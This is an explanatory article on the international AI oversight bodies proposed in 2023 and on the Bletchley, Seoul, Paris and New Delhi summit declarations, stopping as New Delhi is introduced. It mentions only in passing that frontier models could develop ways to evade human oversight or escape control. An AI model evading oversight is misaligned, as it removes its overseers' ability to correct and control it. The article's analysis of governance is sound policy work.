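# International bodies and treaties for AI proposed in 2023, and what became of them

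## What was proposed in 2023 and which bodies served as models

In 2023 several people building advanced artificial intelligence (AI) asked governments to create international bodies to oversee it, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection AI, American companies that were training some of the largest AI models of the time. Some of them wanted an agency that could inspect a company's systems and restrict their release, while others, by the autumn, wanted only a panel of scientists to tell governments the facts. Scholars of international relations drew up detailed designs that year, the Secretary-General of the United Nations supported the idea, and in November the British government held a first summit of governments on AI safety.

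Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. States can record an agreement about frontier AI in a declaration or a treaty. A declaration is a political statement, endorsed by states, that no court or agency can enforce. A treaty is binding under international law on the states that ratify it. Ratification comes after signature and in many countries requires a vote in parliament.

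Most of the proposals borrowed from two existing organisations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites to check that material isn't diverted to weapons. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, has scientists assess published climate research for its 195 member governments, but it has no power to inspect or regulate. A call for "an IAEA for AI" is therefore a call for outside inspectors with a right of entry, while "an IPCC for AI" would only produce an agreed account of the evidence. A full IPCC assessment takes six or seven years, which Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), considered too slow to be useful for a technology that moves as fast as AI.

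### What the companies' founders asked for

The first proposal, for an international inspection authority, came on 22 May in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). In it, the company's co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that within ten years AI systems might exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They thought "superintelligence", by which they meant systems far more capable still, would eventually require something like the IAEA. This authority would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, limit how widely they deployed a system, and set how securely they had to guard it.

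The agency's powers would apply only above a threshold. The three founders left open whether to base it on a model's capability or on resources such as compute, the computation used to train the model. A compute threshold is a number of operations above which rules apply. It is practical because people outside the company can observe it, and the founders hoped that tracking compute and energy use would make the scheme workable. In the sequence they sketched, companies would first adopt parts of the future agency's rules voluntarily, individual countries would then put them into law, and the international body would come last. They also mentioned coordinating the leading developers through a joint project under major governments or an agreed limit on annual growth in AI capability.

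OpenAI proposed that the agency deal only with existential risk and leave matters such as what an AI may say to each country. Companies and open-source projects working below the threshold would not need licences or audits, and the founders judged that the systems of 2023 carried risks comparable to those of other internet technologies. The proposal therefore put no new international burden on any product then on sale, including OpenAI's own. The founders did not explain which states would belong to the agency or what would happen if a member refused to admit inspectors.

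António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, backed the idea in June 2023, according to the Carnegie Endowment paper. His support gave it standing among governments that had no AI industry, but a Secretary-General cannot create an inspectorate, because only states can give one its powers. He could appoint advisers, and he set up a High-Level Advisory Body on AI with 39 experts. Its interim report, published that December, assumed that the world would end up with several institutions.

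A more elaborate scheme came in August from Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who runs a risk consultancy, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind who was by then head of Inflection AI. Bremmer and Suleyman (2023), in *The AI power paradox*, an essay for the journal *Foreign Affairs*, were sceptical of the nuclear comparison. AI systems are far easier to develop, steal and copy than warheads, they argued, and private companies control them. They asked for at least three regimes, each with its own members and tools:

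- A global scientific body on the pattern of the IPCC would establish what AI can do and what risks it carries, forecast scenarios and consider technical policy solutions.
- The United States and China would manage their rivalry through guardrails that a third party polices. The two authors thought that methods of verification from arms control, meaning checks by outsiders that a state does what it has promised, might work for advanced chips and data centres.
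- A "Geotechnology Stability Board" would respond to emergencies. Its pattern was the Financial Stability Board, in which central bankers, finance ministries and regulators look for weaknesses in the world's financial system. The new board would have authority to take a very dangerous model off the internet or to direct national authorities to do so.

The essay calls for binding law more firmly than OpenAI's proposal does. Seven companies, including Inflection, had made voluntary safety pledges to the White House in July. Bremmer and Suleyman welcomed such pledges but said they were no substitute for binding national and international rules. They also insisted that technology companies take part in summits and sign the agreements, with states keeping a final veto.

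Suleyman's book *The Coming Wave*, written with Michael Bhaskar, followed in September. It covers AI and synthetic biology, and its theme is what Suleyman calls containment, which means keeping people in control of technologies that by default get cheaper and spread. In an interview that month for Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), he argued that governments should license powerful AI systems. The book's last chapter sets out ten steps, which start with technical safety and audits and later cover chip supply, company conduct, government competence and popular movements. International alliances are the seventh step. *AI’s Wave*, a review by Mitcham and Fuchs, quotes the book's central demand, for "our generation's equivalent of the nuclear treaty". Suleyman also proposes a regulator, an AI Audit Authority, to monitor developments against objective criteria.

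The chapter cites earlier agreements to show that states can manage this. A blog's summary of it, survival8's *Ten Steps Towards Containment (Ch14)* (2026), lists the ban on laser weapons (the 1995 treaty covers only those that blind people), the limits on the spread of nuclear weapons and the phasing-out of CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. These are weaker precedents for AI than they look. Each concerns a weapon or a family of chemicals that a specialist can identify on sight or by test, and few people lost much from the ban on blinding lasers. Suleyman holds that AI is hard to contain because it is general, and that a technology with a single task would be much easier to contain. In *Containment for AI* (2024), he described even nuclear weapons as a partial and uneasy exception to the rule that technologies spread.

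Reviewers disagreed about what was wrong with the programme. Mitcham and Fuchs found much of it naive and asked whether any conceivable nation or multilateral body could detect and prevent dangerous AI development worldwide. Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), in *The Coming Wave*, a review for an American military journal, thought Suleyman too attached to the nation-state. In their view, containment has to be international, which would require states to give up some sovereignty. Both complaints concern whether rival governments will give up any freedom of action.

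By October Suleyman was asking governments for much less. *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman and Schmidt, 2023), published on 19 October, dropped the arms-control regime and the emergency board and kept the scientific panel. Suleyman and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argued that lawmakers did not yet understand what AI was, how fast it was developing or where the main risks lay, and needed to know this before they regulated it. They admired the IPCC because it does no research of its own and proposes no policy, and so avoids the conflicts of interest that come with a more active role. Computer scientists, rather than diplomats and political appointees, would staff and lead the new body. They said it would be cheap and "above all achievable".

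A fuller outline came out on 27 October, days before the British summit. Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023), in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, were seven people of some weight in Washington and Silicon Valley. Besides Suleyman, Schmidt and Bremmer they were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment; Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND; the historian and former diplomat Philip Zelikow; and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. They gave the panel seven design principles:

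1. It draws experts from around the world, so that governments and companies everywhere trust the results.
2. Science leads the work, free of commercial bias.
3. The subject is safety and security, and other questions about AI go to other forums.
4. The panel protects companies' intellectual property, so that they feel able to share information in detail.
5. It avoids acquiring any power to regulate or make policy.
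6. It develops benchmarks, meaning standard tests of what AI can do, that countries recognise.
7. Its funding is stable enough to keep its analysis independent.

IPAIS would report regularly on the state of AI, its risks and the likely dates of technical milestones. At first it would only find facts. Its proposers left funding, international support and the form of its governance for further discussion, and hoped that success would lead to more cooperation.

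Climate scientists publish most of what the IPCC needs, whereas much of the leading work on AI takes place inside companies. Under the fourth and fifth principles, IPAIS would have had no right to demand information about that work. Suleyman and Schmidt expected companies to get into the habit of sharing it with a trusted body, and the panel would have used public information where they still refused. This would have made the panel easy to accept, but each company would have decided how much to tell it.

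### The scholars' versions

In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) trace the idea of an IPCC for AI to 2018, when France and Canada planned an Intergovernmental Panel on AI. The plan became the Global Partnership on AI, which had 29 members but never gained the authority its founders intended. In their literature review, Maas and Villalobos counted 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven types.

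The most influential classification, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023), was shorter. Eleven researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities wrote it. The paper first lists the jobs that might need doing across borders, from safety research to control over chips, then divides them among four proposed bodies, each resembling bodies in other fields.

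| Proposed body | What it would do | Relatives in other fields | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on opportunities and risks | IPCC and a similar panel on biodiversity | Little research to assess; political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | IAEA; the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO); the Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering | Standards lag behind the technology; states need a reason to join |
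| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and widen access to it | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poor countries; the IAEA's bank of nuclear fuel | Useful systems may also be dangerous ones; access alone does little for countries without infrastructure |
| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers together and give them computing power and models | CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics | Companies may withhold models; safety researchers may leave the companies that need them |

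Ho and colleagues were less confident about a scientific panel than Suleyman and Schmidt would be three months later. They thought the aim was worthwhile but doubted that a commission with broad political representation could reach agreement. One recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 papers, but there was no comparable body of research on the risks of advanced AI. They thought faster, less formal panels of advisers might work better.

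Ho and colleagues described several ways to monitor governments, some more intrusive than others. In the least intrusive, governments report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. In a stricter version, an organisation checks whether governments have adopted and enforced good rules, as happens in aviation and shipping. In the most intrusive, inspectors visit large data centres, as the IAEA's inspectors visit nuclear sites. Because states are harder to persuade when monitoring is more intrusive, Ho and colleagues suggested rewarding those that accept the rules, possibly with access to the Collaborative's technology or to computing power.

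*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, August 2023) addressed that incentive problem with the most complete mechanism proposed that year. Under the proposal, an International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions, meaning states with their laws and regulators, and those regulators would oversee the companies. Trager, Harack and colleagues limited the proposal to civilian AI because they expected military arms control to be slower and harder.

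Under the scheme, states with leading AI industries first regulate them through licences and legal liability, and help other states build similar regulators. A group of states then founds the organisation, which writes minimum standards with the national regulators. The organisation checks whether each jurisdiction's law contains the standards and whether its authorities can reliably enforce them. A state that passes gets a certificate.

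A country that lets anyone train large models without a licence fails to qualify. The other members then use their own trade law to refuse goods whose supply chains contain AI from that country, and they can stop selling it specialised chips and other things that AI developers need. The organisation itself cannot fine the country or send in inspectors. A government that wants an AI industry with customers abroad therefore loses more by staying out than by adopting the standards.

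Trager and colleagues sketched three kinds of licence as an example of what the standards might require. The first would cover any model that takes more than, say, 10^24 (a trillion trillion) operations to train, and the second would cover the companies that train such models. The third would cover data centres above a certain size, perhaps 1,000 high-end chips. Their operators could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers and would have to report when a customer trains a frontier model.

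Civil aviation already works much like this. ICAO, a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but it does not ground airlines. The American aviation regulator can bar the airlines of a country that falls short, and China and the European Union have related policies, so any country that wants its airlines to fly to the largest markets must meet at least some of the standards. Similarly, ports turn away or detain ships from states that neglect the shipping rules.

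Trager and colleagues also considered a stronger version, in which a state must write the trade restrictions into its own law before it can receive a certificate. International agreements are usually weakened because punishing an offender is a burden that each government would rather leave to another. Under the stronger version, punishment happens by default, and governments that want to avoid it have to organise. The team cited research on the effects of treaties, which found that agreements with enforcement provisions tied to trade and finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. They acknowledged that such an agreement takes more political will to launch, and that if one large market left, others might follow until only the weaker version, or no agreement at all, remained.

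The arrangement appeals to states with frontier companies because their own officials deal with those companies, which gives foreign inspectors fewer chances to carry off secrets. Enforcement is harder, because a customs officer can stop an aircraft part more easily than a model accessed over the internet. Trager and colleagues conceded that export controls would have to evolve to cope with software. The incentive to join would be strong for a small country that needs foreign markets and chips, but if the United States or China declined, the members would have to cut themselves off from one of the main suppliers of the technology. Trager and colleagues recognised that the great powers' interests diverge over AI in a way they do not over aviation safety, so they left open whether the organisation should belong to the UN.

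### Early objections and the replies

Some critics thought it was too early for a scientific panel. Maas and Villalobos describe the objection that the IPCC followed almost two decades of multilateral assessments, and that there is far less scientific agreement on some of AI's risks than on climate. Other researchers pointed out that people who study digital technologies often cannot get the data they need because companies hold it. With so little evidence, a panel that announces a consensus may entrench its members' views. IPAIS was open to this criticism because it would have examined only safety and security. In their Carnegie Endowment paper, Klein and Patrick observed that policymakers in poorer countries tend to talk about what AI could do for development, and that prominent initiatives underrepresent them.

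The IPAIS principles called for experts from every region and a subject narrow enough to handle. Ho and colleagues had already noted that wide representation can make agreement harder to reach, so the two principles are in tension. Klein and Patrick suggested several panels for separate aspects of AI, as the ozone treaty has separate panels for science, environmental effects and technology. This would prevent one view of risk from representing the whole subject, but it would not provide access to the companies' data.

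Another complaint was about who was making the proposals. Altman, Amodei and Suleyman ran companies that the new bodies would monitor, and the scholars included employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. Some of what they proposed suited their employers, such as OpenAI's exemption for everything below a high threshold and the IPAIS promise to protect intellectual property. Bremmer and Suleyman argued that governments neither understand nor control AI, and that rules made without the companies that do will fail. They also wrote that states should have the final say and guard against regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer its own regulator.

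That is a good argument for hearing the companies and obtaining their information, but a much weaker one for letting them sign the rules as parties. The phrase "guard against capture" describes a danger but no safeguard. Trager and colleagues had a concrete safeguard to point to in the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber. It divides its general assembly into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal votes, so that business cannot outvote everyone else.

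The objection that has held up best is that no single agency was ever likely. Klein and Patrick wrote that the search for one had already faded by March 2024. They forecast a "regime complex", a set of overlapping bodies with different members and tasks and no authority at the top. Climate policy is organised this way, with treaties, scientific panels, development banks and coalitions of cities. Klein and Patrick thought that AI raises too many separate problems for one organisation, and that the rivalry between the United States and China makes a universal treaty improbable. They judged treaties impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term and expected declarations and codes of conduct to come first. They also predicted that a scientific body would arrive quickly, common standards would take longer, and agreement on collective security would be the hardest to reach.

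Klein and Patrick recognised that bodies in a patchwork duplicate one another's work and leave gaps, that nobody can hold the whole to account, and that a government that dislikes one forum can turn to another or start its own. Seven months earlier, Bremmer and Suleyman had rejected piecemeal regulation outright, arguing that one dangerous model from one unregulated country could do damage everywhere. The two positions are compatible, because Klein and Patrick were forecasting what states will accept, while Bremmer and Suleyman were judging how much protection the world needs. If both are right, states will accept less than is needed.

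### Five questions for any such body

Readers can tell little about what an organisation can do from a name like "panel", "network" or "agency". The 2023 proposals differ mainly on five questions, which also apply to every body that governments have set up since.

1. Who belongs to it? A body open to all states has legitimacy and tends to be slow. Small groups of like-minded states move faster and may find it harder to enlist the rest later. Some organisations give the strongest members a guaranteed place: the IAEA reserves seats on its board for the ten states most advanced in atomic technology.
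2. Who picks the experts? Governments nominate the IPCC's authors. In a young field without settled standards of expertise, whoever chooses the members has a large say in the findings.
3. What access does it have? A body may depend on published work, on whatever companies volunteer, or on a legal right to test systems and enter buildings.
4. Do its rules bind anyone? They may be findings that governments are free to ignore, voluntary standards, or obligations under a treaty.
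5. What happens to a state or company that refuses? The IAEA can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, whose members may disagree about what to do. Under Trager and colleagues' scheme the state loses trade. OpenAI's proposal and the plan for IPAIS specified no consequence.

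## Summit declarations, from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first intergovernmental summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, five days after Suleyman, Amodei and their co-authors published the IPAIS outline. Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. All four ended in declarations, which governments can agree on within months because no parliament has to ratify them and nobody has to set up an organisation first.

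### How a summit produces a text

The host government chooses the theme and the guests. Britain focused on safety and limited its meeting to about 100 people from some 30 countries, mainly those with more advanced AI. France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and hosted more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, wrote in *France's AI Action Summit* that the longer guest list made consensus much harder to reach but helped France attract investment.

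Diplomats and experts then negotiate a text, usually for weeks, and put brackets around the passages they cannot agree on, according to the news site Worldcrunch. Leaders try to settle those passages when they meet.

Leaders had little left to settle at the AI summits. *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, printed a draft of the Paris Statement dated 30 January 2025 that already had nearly all the final wording. The governments of the European Union voted in writing, without meeting, on whether to endorse the statement. According to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), the vote opened on 5 February and closed the next evening, four days before the summit began, with every delegation in favour.

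The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) contains a version dated 7 February, which differs substantively from the final text in only one sentence. In the earlier version, officials wrote that they had worked towards a map of existing AI governance, whereas signatories of the final text only take note of the discussions in other forums. A footnote to the earlier version limits the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits", so the series has left military AI aside.

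A year later, officials again settled nearly all of the text before the summit. The draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), which they circulated on 10 February 2026, is almost word for word the text that governments endorsed in New Delhi. By the time national leaders arrive at a summit, their main remaining decision is whether to sign.

The AI summits have no secretariat. Many treaties have one, a permanent staff that collects reports from members and can point out who is late. After each AI summit, a new host takes over and can build on the earlier promises or leave them out. A government that wants to know whether the others have kept their promises must find out for itself.

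The four summits produced five main texts for governments:

| Summit | Text | Endorsed by | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 states and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 10 states and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 states and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
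| Paris, February 2025 | Paris Statement | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission at first; 61 states later | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 90 states, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Bletchley: agreement on the danger

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) states that particular risks arise at the frontier of AI. These include deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system may act in ways its makers did not want. The governments at Bletchley were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier systems that amplify disinformation. They warned of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The declaration also covers bias, privacy, human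 rights and the digital divide, which probably made it easier to sign for governments with other priorities.

The British government emphasized in its announcement that both the United States and China had agreed to the declaration (UK government, 2023). Companies in those two countries train most frontier models, and the two governments had made few other joint statements on the subject. Their agreement showed that officials from rival powers could describe the same risk in the same words. Agreeing was easy for both governments because the declaration required almost nothing of them.

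The Bletchley Declaration's commitments are much softer than its account of the risk. Signatories set an agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and developing their own risk-based policies, while "recognising our approaches may differ". They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. They said companies that build unusually powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility to test them, and encouraged those companies to be open about their plans. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times between them, so a government could do nothing and still claim to have complied. The only promise with a date was to meet again in 2024.

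On the second day, a smaller group of ten states and the EU went further, joining ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, in a statement on testing advanced models (UK government, *Safety Testing*, 2023). China did not join. The summit also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

Four large developers agreed at Bletchley to let the British government's new AI Safety Institute examine their models before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had yet to provide that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, published a month later. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible department whether voluntary promises were enough, it replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

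### Seoul: promises with a deadline

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit, largely by video link, on 21 and 22 May 2024. It produced three sets of promises, two of them specific enough for an outsider to check.

The leaders' text was the least specific. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, lists ten countries and the EU as signatories, the same eleven parties that had backed the testing statement at Bletchley. The leaders treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals, and in the UK government's version they also called for cooperation to promote democratic values and the rule of law. An annex on cooperation in safety science led to the international network of AI institutes.

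On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Most of the Bletchley countries signed again, but Brazil, China and Ireland did not. Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories. China sent a delegation to the ministers' meeting but stayed out of the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). The countries willing to start defining risk thresholds in May were therefore fewer and less politically diverse than those that had agreed in November that AI posed a danger.

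The ministers said they would identify when a frontier model's risks would be severe without measures to reduce them, and define the capabilities that could create such risks. The UK government's release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, gives the example of helping someone build biological or chemical weapons, and MLex's summary adds developing ways to evade human oversight. These thresholds depend on what the finished model can do, which somebody has to test, whereas the thresholds in the 2023 proposals were based on compute.

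Shared thresholds would have given governments a common standard for what is too dangerous. Without one, a state that objects to a foreign company's model has only its own opinion to cite. The ministers aimed to make progress by the summit in France the following February, but they committed only to "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before then.

The remaining promises came from sixteen companies, which signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK government, 2024). Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the American signatories, along with Mistral AI from France, Cohere from Canada, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu.ai from China. Zhipu.ai signed even though the Chinese government signed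 nothing at the summit.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it will measure the risks of its models and the thresholds at which it would find those risks intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They would take advice from governments and AI safety institutes on the thresholds, according to a UK government release, but the decision stayed with each company.

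### Whether anyone kept the Seoul promises

Both the companies and the ministers had until the Paris summit, less than nine months away.

Caroli of CSIS wrote after the summit that many of the companies had met the deadline, although none presented its framework there, preferring to show new products. She gave no figure, and the Seoul texts did not make anyone responsible for producing one. This is a weakness in a voluntary scheme, because the only penalty for failing to publish is embarrassment, and that depends on somebody keeping a public list of which companies are late.

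The British government, which had helped to arrange the commitments, did not offer such a list. It added more companies to the signatories on 7 February 2025, just before the summit. In July 2025 a member of parliament asked what it was doing to ensure that all of them kept their commitments. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces the reply from the minister Feryal Clark. She said that the government expected signatories to stand by their agreements, and that its institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, was continuing to discuss frameworks with all major developers. She did not name any company that had fallen short or say what the government would do about one.

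Even a complete count of published frameworks would not show whether any company had held back a model because of one. Each company writes its own thresholds, usually runs its own tests and decides for itself whether a model has passed. An outsider would need an inspector's access to check, and no summit text provides for that access.

The governments did worse than the companies. No summit has adopted the thresholds for severe risk that the 27 ministers set out to identify. The final Paris Statement contains no thresholds and no plan for developing them, as Transformer had already noticed in the leaked draft. The New Delhi Declaration, issued 21 months after Seoul, contains no thresholds either.

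The companies had an easier task, since each could write its framework alone and set thresholds that suited its plans. The ministers needed 27 governments to agree on technical limits while the field's tests were still immature. They also needed France, the next host, to put the subject on the agenda, but France had other priorities.

### Paris: the text and its signatories

France and India chaired the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. Its declaration, the "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet", affirmed six priorities: wider access to AI; AI that is open, ethical, safe and trustworthy; innovation without market concentration; good effects on work; environmental sustainability; and better coordination in international governance.

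Founding members launched a platform and incubator for "public interest AI", which would help countries with data, computing power, audits and training. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency, and planned a network of observatories to study AI's effects on employment. Climate Action reported that the agency's head, Fatih Birol, announced at the summit that the energy observatory would launch on 10 April. The signatories also reaffirmed their commitment to two new UN bodies, a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.

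Safety takes up one short paragraph, in which the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and said they would keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity" and continue work on transparency. They did not repeat the Bletchley wording about catastrophic harm or loss of control.

The first list of signatories, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with the text, has 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission. The French presidency had said that more countries might sign, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025), and Climate Action later counted 61 states. China, India, Germany, Japan and Brazil all signed. *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, by the AI forecaster Peter Wildeford, lists Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines as missing,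 along with the United States and Britain. Six of the 28 states that signed at Bletchley therefore did not sign in Paris, though the press paid attention only to the United States and Britain.

### Why the United States refused

The United States never gave official reasons, as the Law Gazette, a magazine for English lawyers, reported at the time. The public had only a speech by Vice President JD Vance on 11 February and some accounts from officials of other countries.

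Vance told the leaders that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He made four points, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). First, American AI technology would remain the world's standard, and the United States wanted to be other countries' preferred partner. Second, excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". Third, AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and American AI would not become a tool for censorship. Fourth, the administration would make sure that AI created jobs for American workers.

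In support of the second point, he said that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit established companies. He complained that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, imposes endless legal costs on smaller firms, and that some firms avoid the problem by shutting out European users. He attacked the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content, for making companies police what governments regard as misinformation. The administration was troubled by reports that foreign governments were considering tighter rules for American technology companies, and he said America "cannot and will not accept that".

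Most newspapers quoted Vance's line that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", as The Spectator's *Read* has it. He qualified this by saying he did not mean that all safety concerns "go out the window", a remark that The Daily Signal's *Vance Outlines Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025) included in its friendly account of the speech. He still asked for international regulatory regimes, but ones that foster AI "rather than strangle it". He also warned governments against cheap technology from authoritarian states, saying that such partnerships mean "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", in the version DW printed.

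Most of these complaints were about binding European laws. The Paris Statement was not binding, so the Americans cannot have feared its obligations. An official from a signatory country said the statement's language on multilateralism had put the United States off, according to Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, a repost of a *Financial Times* report. One of the statement's six priorities was better coordination in "international governance". Caroli also lists references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment among the reported objections. These accounts are second-hand, and one comes from a country that signed. But they fit the text, which contains all of those words, and an administration that had taken office three weeks earlier and was hostile to that vocabulary at home.

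### Why Britain refused

Britain's refusal was more surprising, because Britain had started the summit series. A spokesperson told the BBC that the government agreed with much of the text but felt that the declaration "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and failed to address harder questions about national security and the challenge AI poses to it. *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (LBC, 2025) reports that Downing Street said the text did not reflect the British position on "opportunity and security".

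In a March 2025 answer to parliament, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Clark said that Britain had worked hard to get wording that balanced the two but had been unable to agree on every part. She added that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability, cybersecurity and AI's effect on the workforce. That July another minister, Twycross (2025), repeated the February explanation almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords.

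Observers had trouble connecting these reasons to the text. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. A person close to the government told the *Financial Times* that the wording was "too restrictive", although the official complaint was that it was too vague. Ministers did not publish the wording they had asked for, so nobody outside the negotiations could judge how far apart the two sides were.

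Many people suspected that Britain was following Washington. Downing Street denied it and said the decision was about "our own national interest". *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, a University of Oxford commentary, attributed the refusal to strategic alignment with the United States and an existing British preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the decision because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. Both are outsiders' readings of the government's motives, and they show only that the suspicion was reasonable. A safety-minded government might well have had the reasons Britain stated. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the British institute, had told Transformer before the summit that the draft contained "nothing except for platitudes". He advised Britain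 to consider declining if the Americans did.

The British government refused to sign a statement that praised its own summit. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, thought the refusal would undercut Britain's credibility as a leader on trustworthy AI.

### The dispute over what Paris left out

Researchers and campaigners worried about dangerous AI had the opposite objection to Vance's. They thought the Paris Statement had abandoned the subject. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, told Transformer that the text was devoid of any action on AI risk. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign. Bengio and Amodei both called the summit a missed opportunity, and Amodei wanted greater urgency given the speed of progress, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI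 summit* (2025) and Caroli's account.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Euronews (2025) that the text's weakness "led countries not to sign". This fits Britain's stated complaint about national security but nothing the American side said, since Vance objected to too much caution. A stronger passage on catastrophic risk might have persuaded Britain to sign, but it would hardly have persuaded the United States.

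One of the organisers' answers came from Anne Bouverot, the French president's envoy in charge of the summit, who had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was no evidence for them. That claim was hard to maintain in the week after Bengio and about 100 other experts had published the first Safety Report, which assessed those risks at length. One can doubt how likely the risks are, as a number of the report's contributors did, without claiming there is no evidence for them.

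President Macron gave a better defence, disputing that the summit had given up on rules. "We need these rules for AI to move forward", he said, and he asked for a "framework of trust" that would protect privacy and creativity and prevent the use of AI for mass control. Stieffatre's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* reports that he wanted the work on international governance to continue. On this view, people will not adopt a technology they distrust, so regulation serves the industry as well as the public. This argument supports rules on privacy and surveillance, but it doesn't address what governments should do about a model that helps someone make a weapon.

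The organisers could also point to seven months of preparation. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, published by the working group's co-chairs, Abhishek Singh for India and Henri Verdier for France, describes how 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups met to find points of consensus and to map the field, from technical standards to safety frameworks. The leaders' text no longer included the sentence about a map.

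Some commentators thought France was right to move the summit's focus away from safety. *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, in Tech Policy Press, called the risks discussed at Bletchley and Seoul far-fetched and welcomed their absence in Paris. It argued that the earlier summits had focused on safety and excluded almost every other concern. By the same reasoning, the United States and Britain should have signed, because their signatures would have confirmed the shift.

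This argument has some merit. Governments in poor countries have urgent reasons to care about access, energy and jobs, and the countries invited to Bletchley were mostly those with strong technology sectors. But France could have added those subjects without dropping the thresholds, which governments including its own had promised nine months earlier. A sentence setting a new deadline for that work would have fitted easily beside the paragraphs on energy.

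### New Delhi: a text everyone could sign

After Paris, some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for no more summits and concentrating on the UN and other existing forums. India went ahead with its own, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026.

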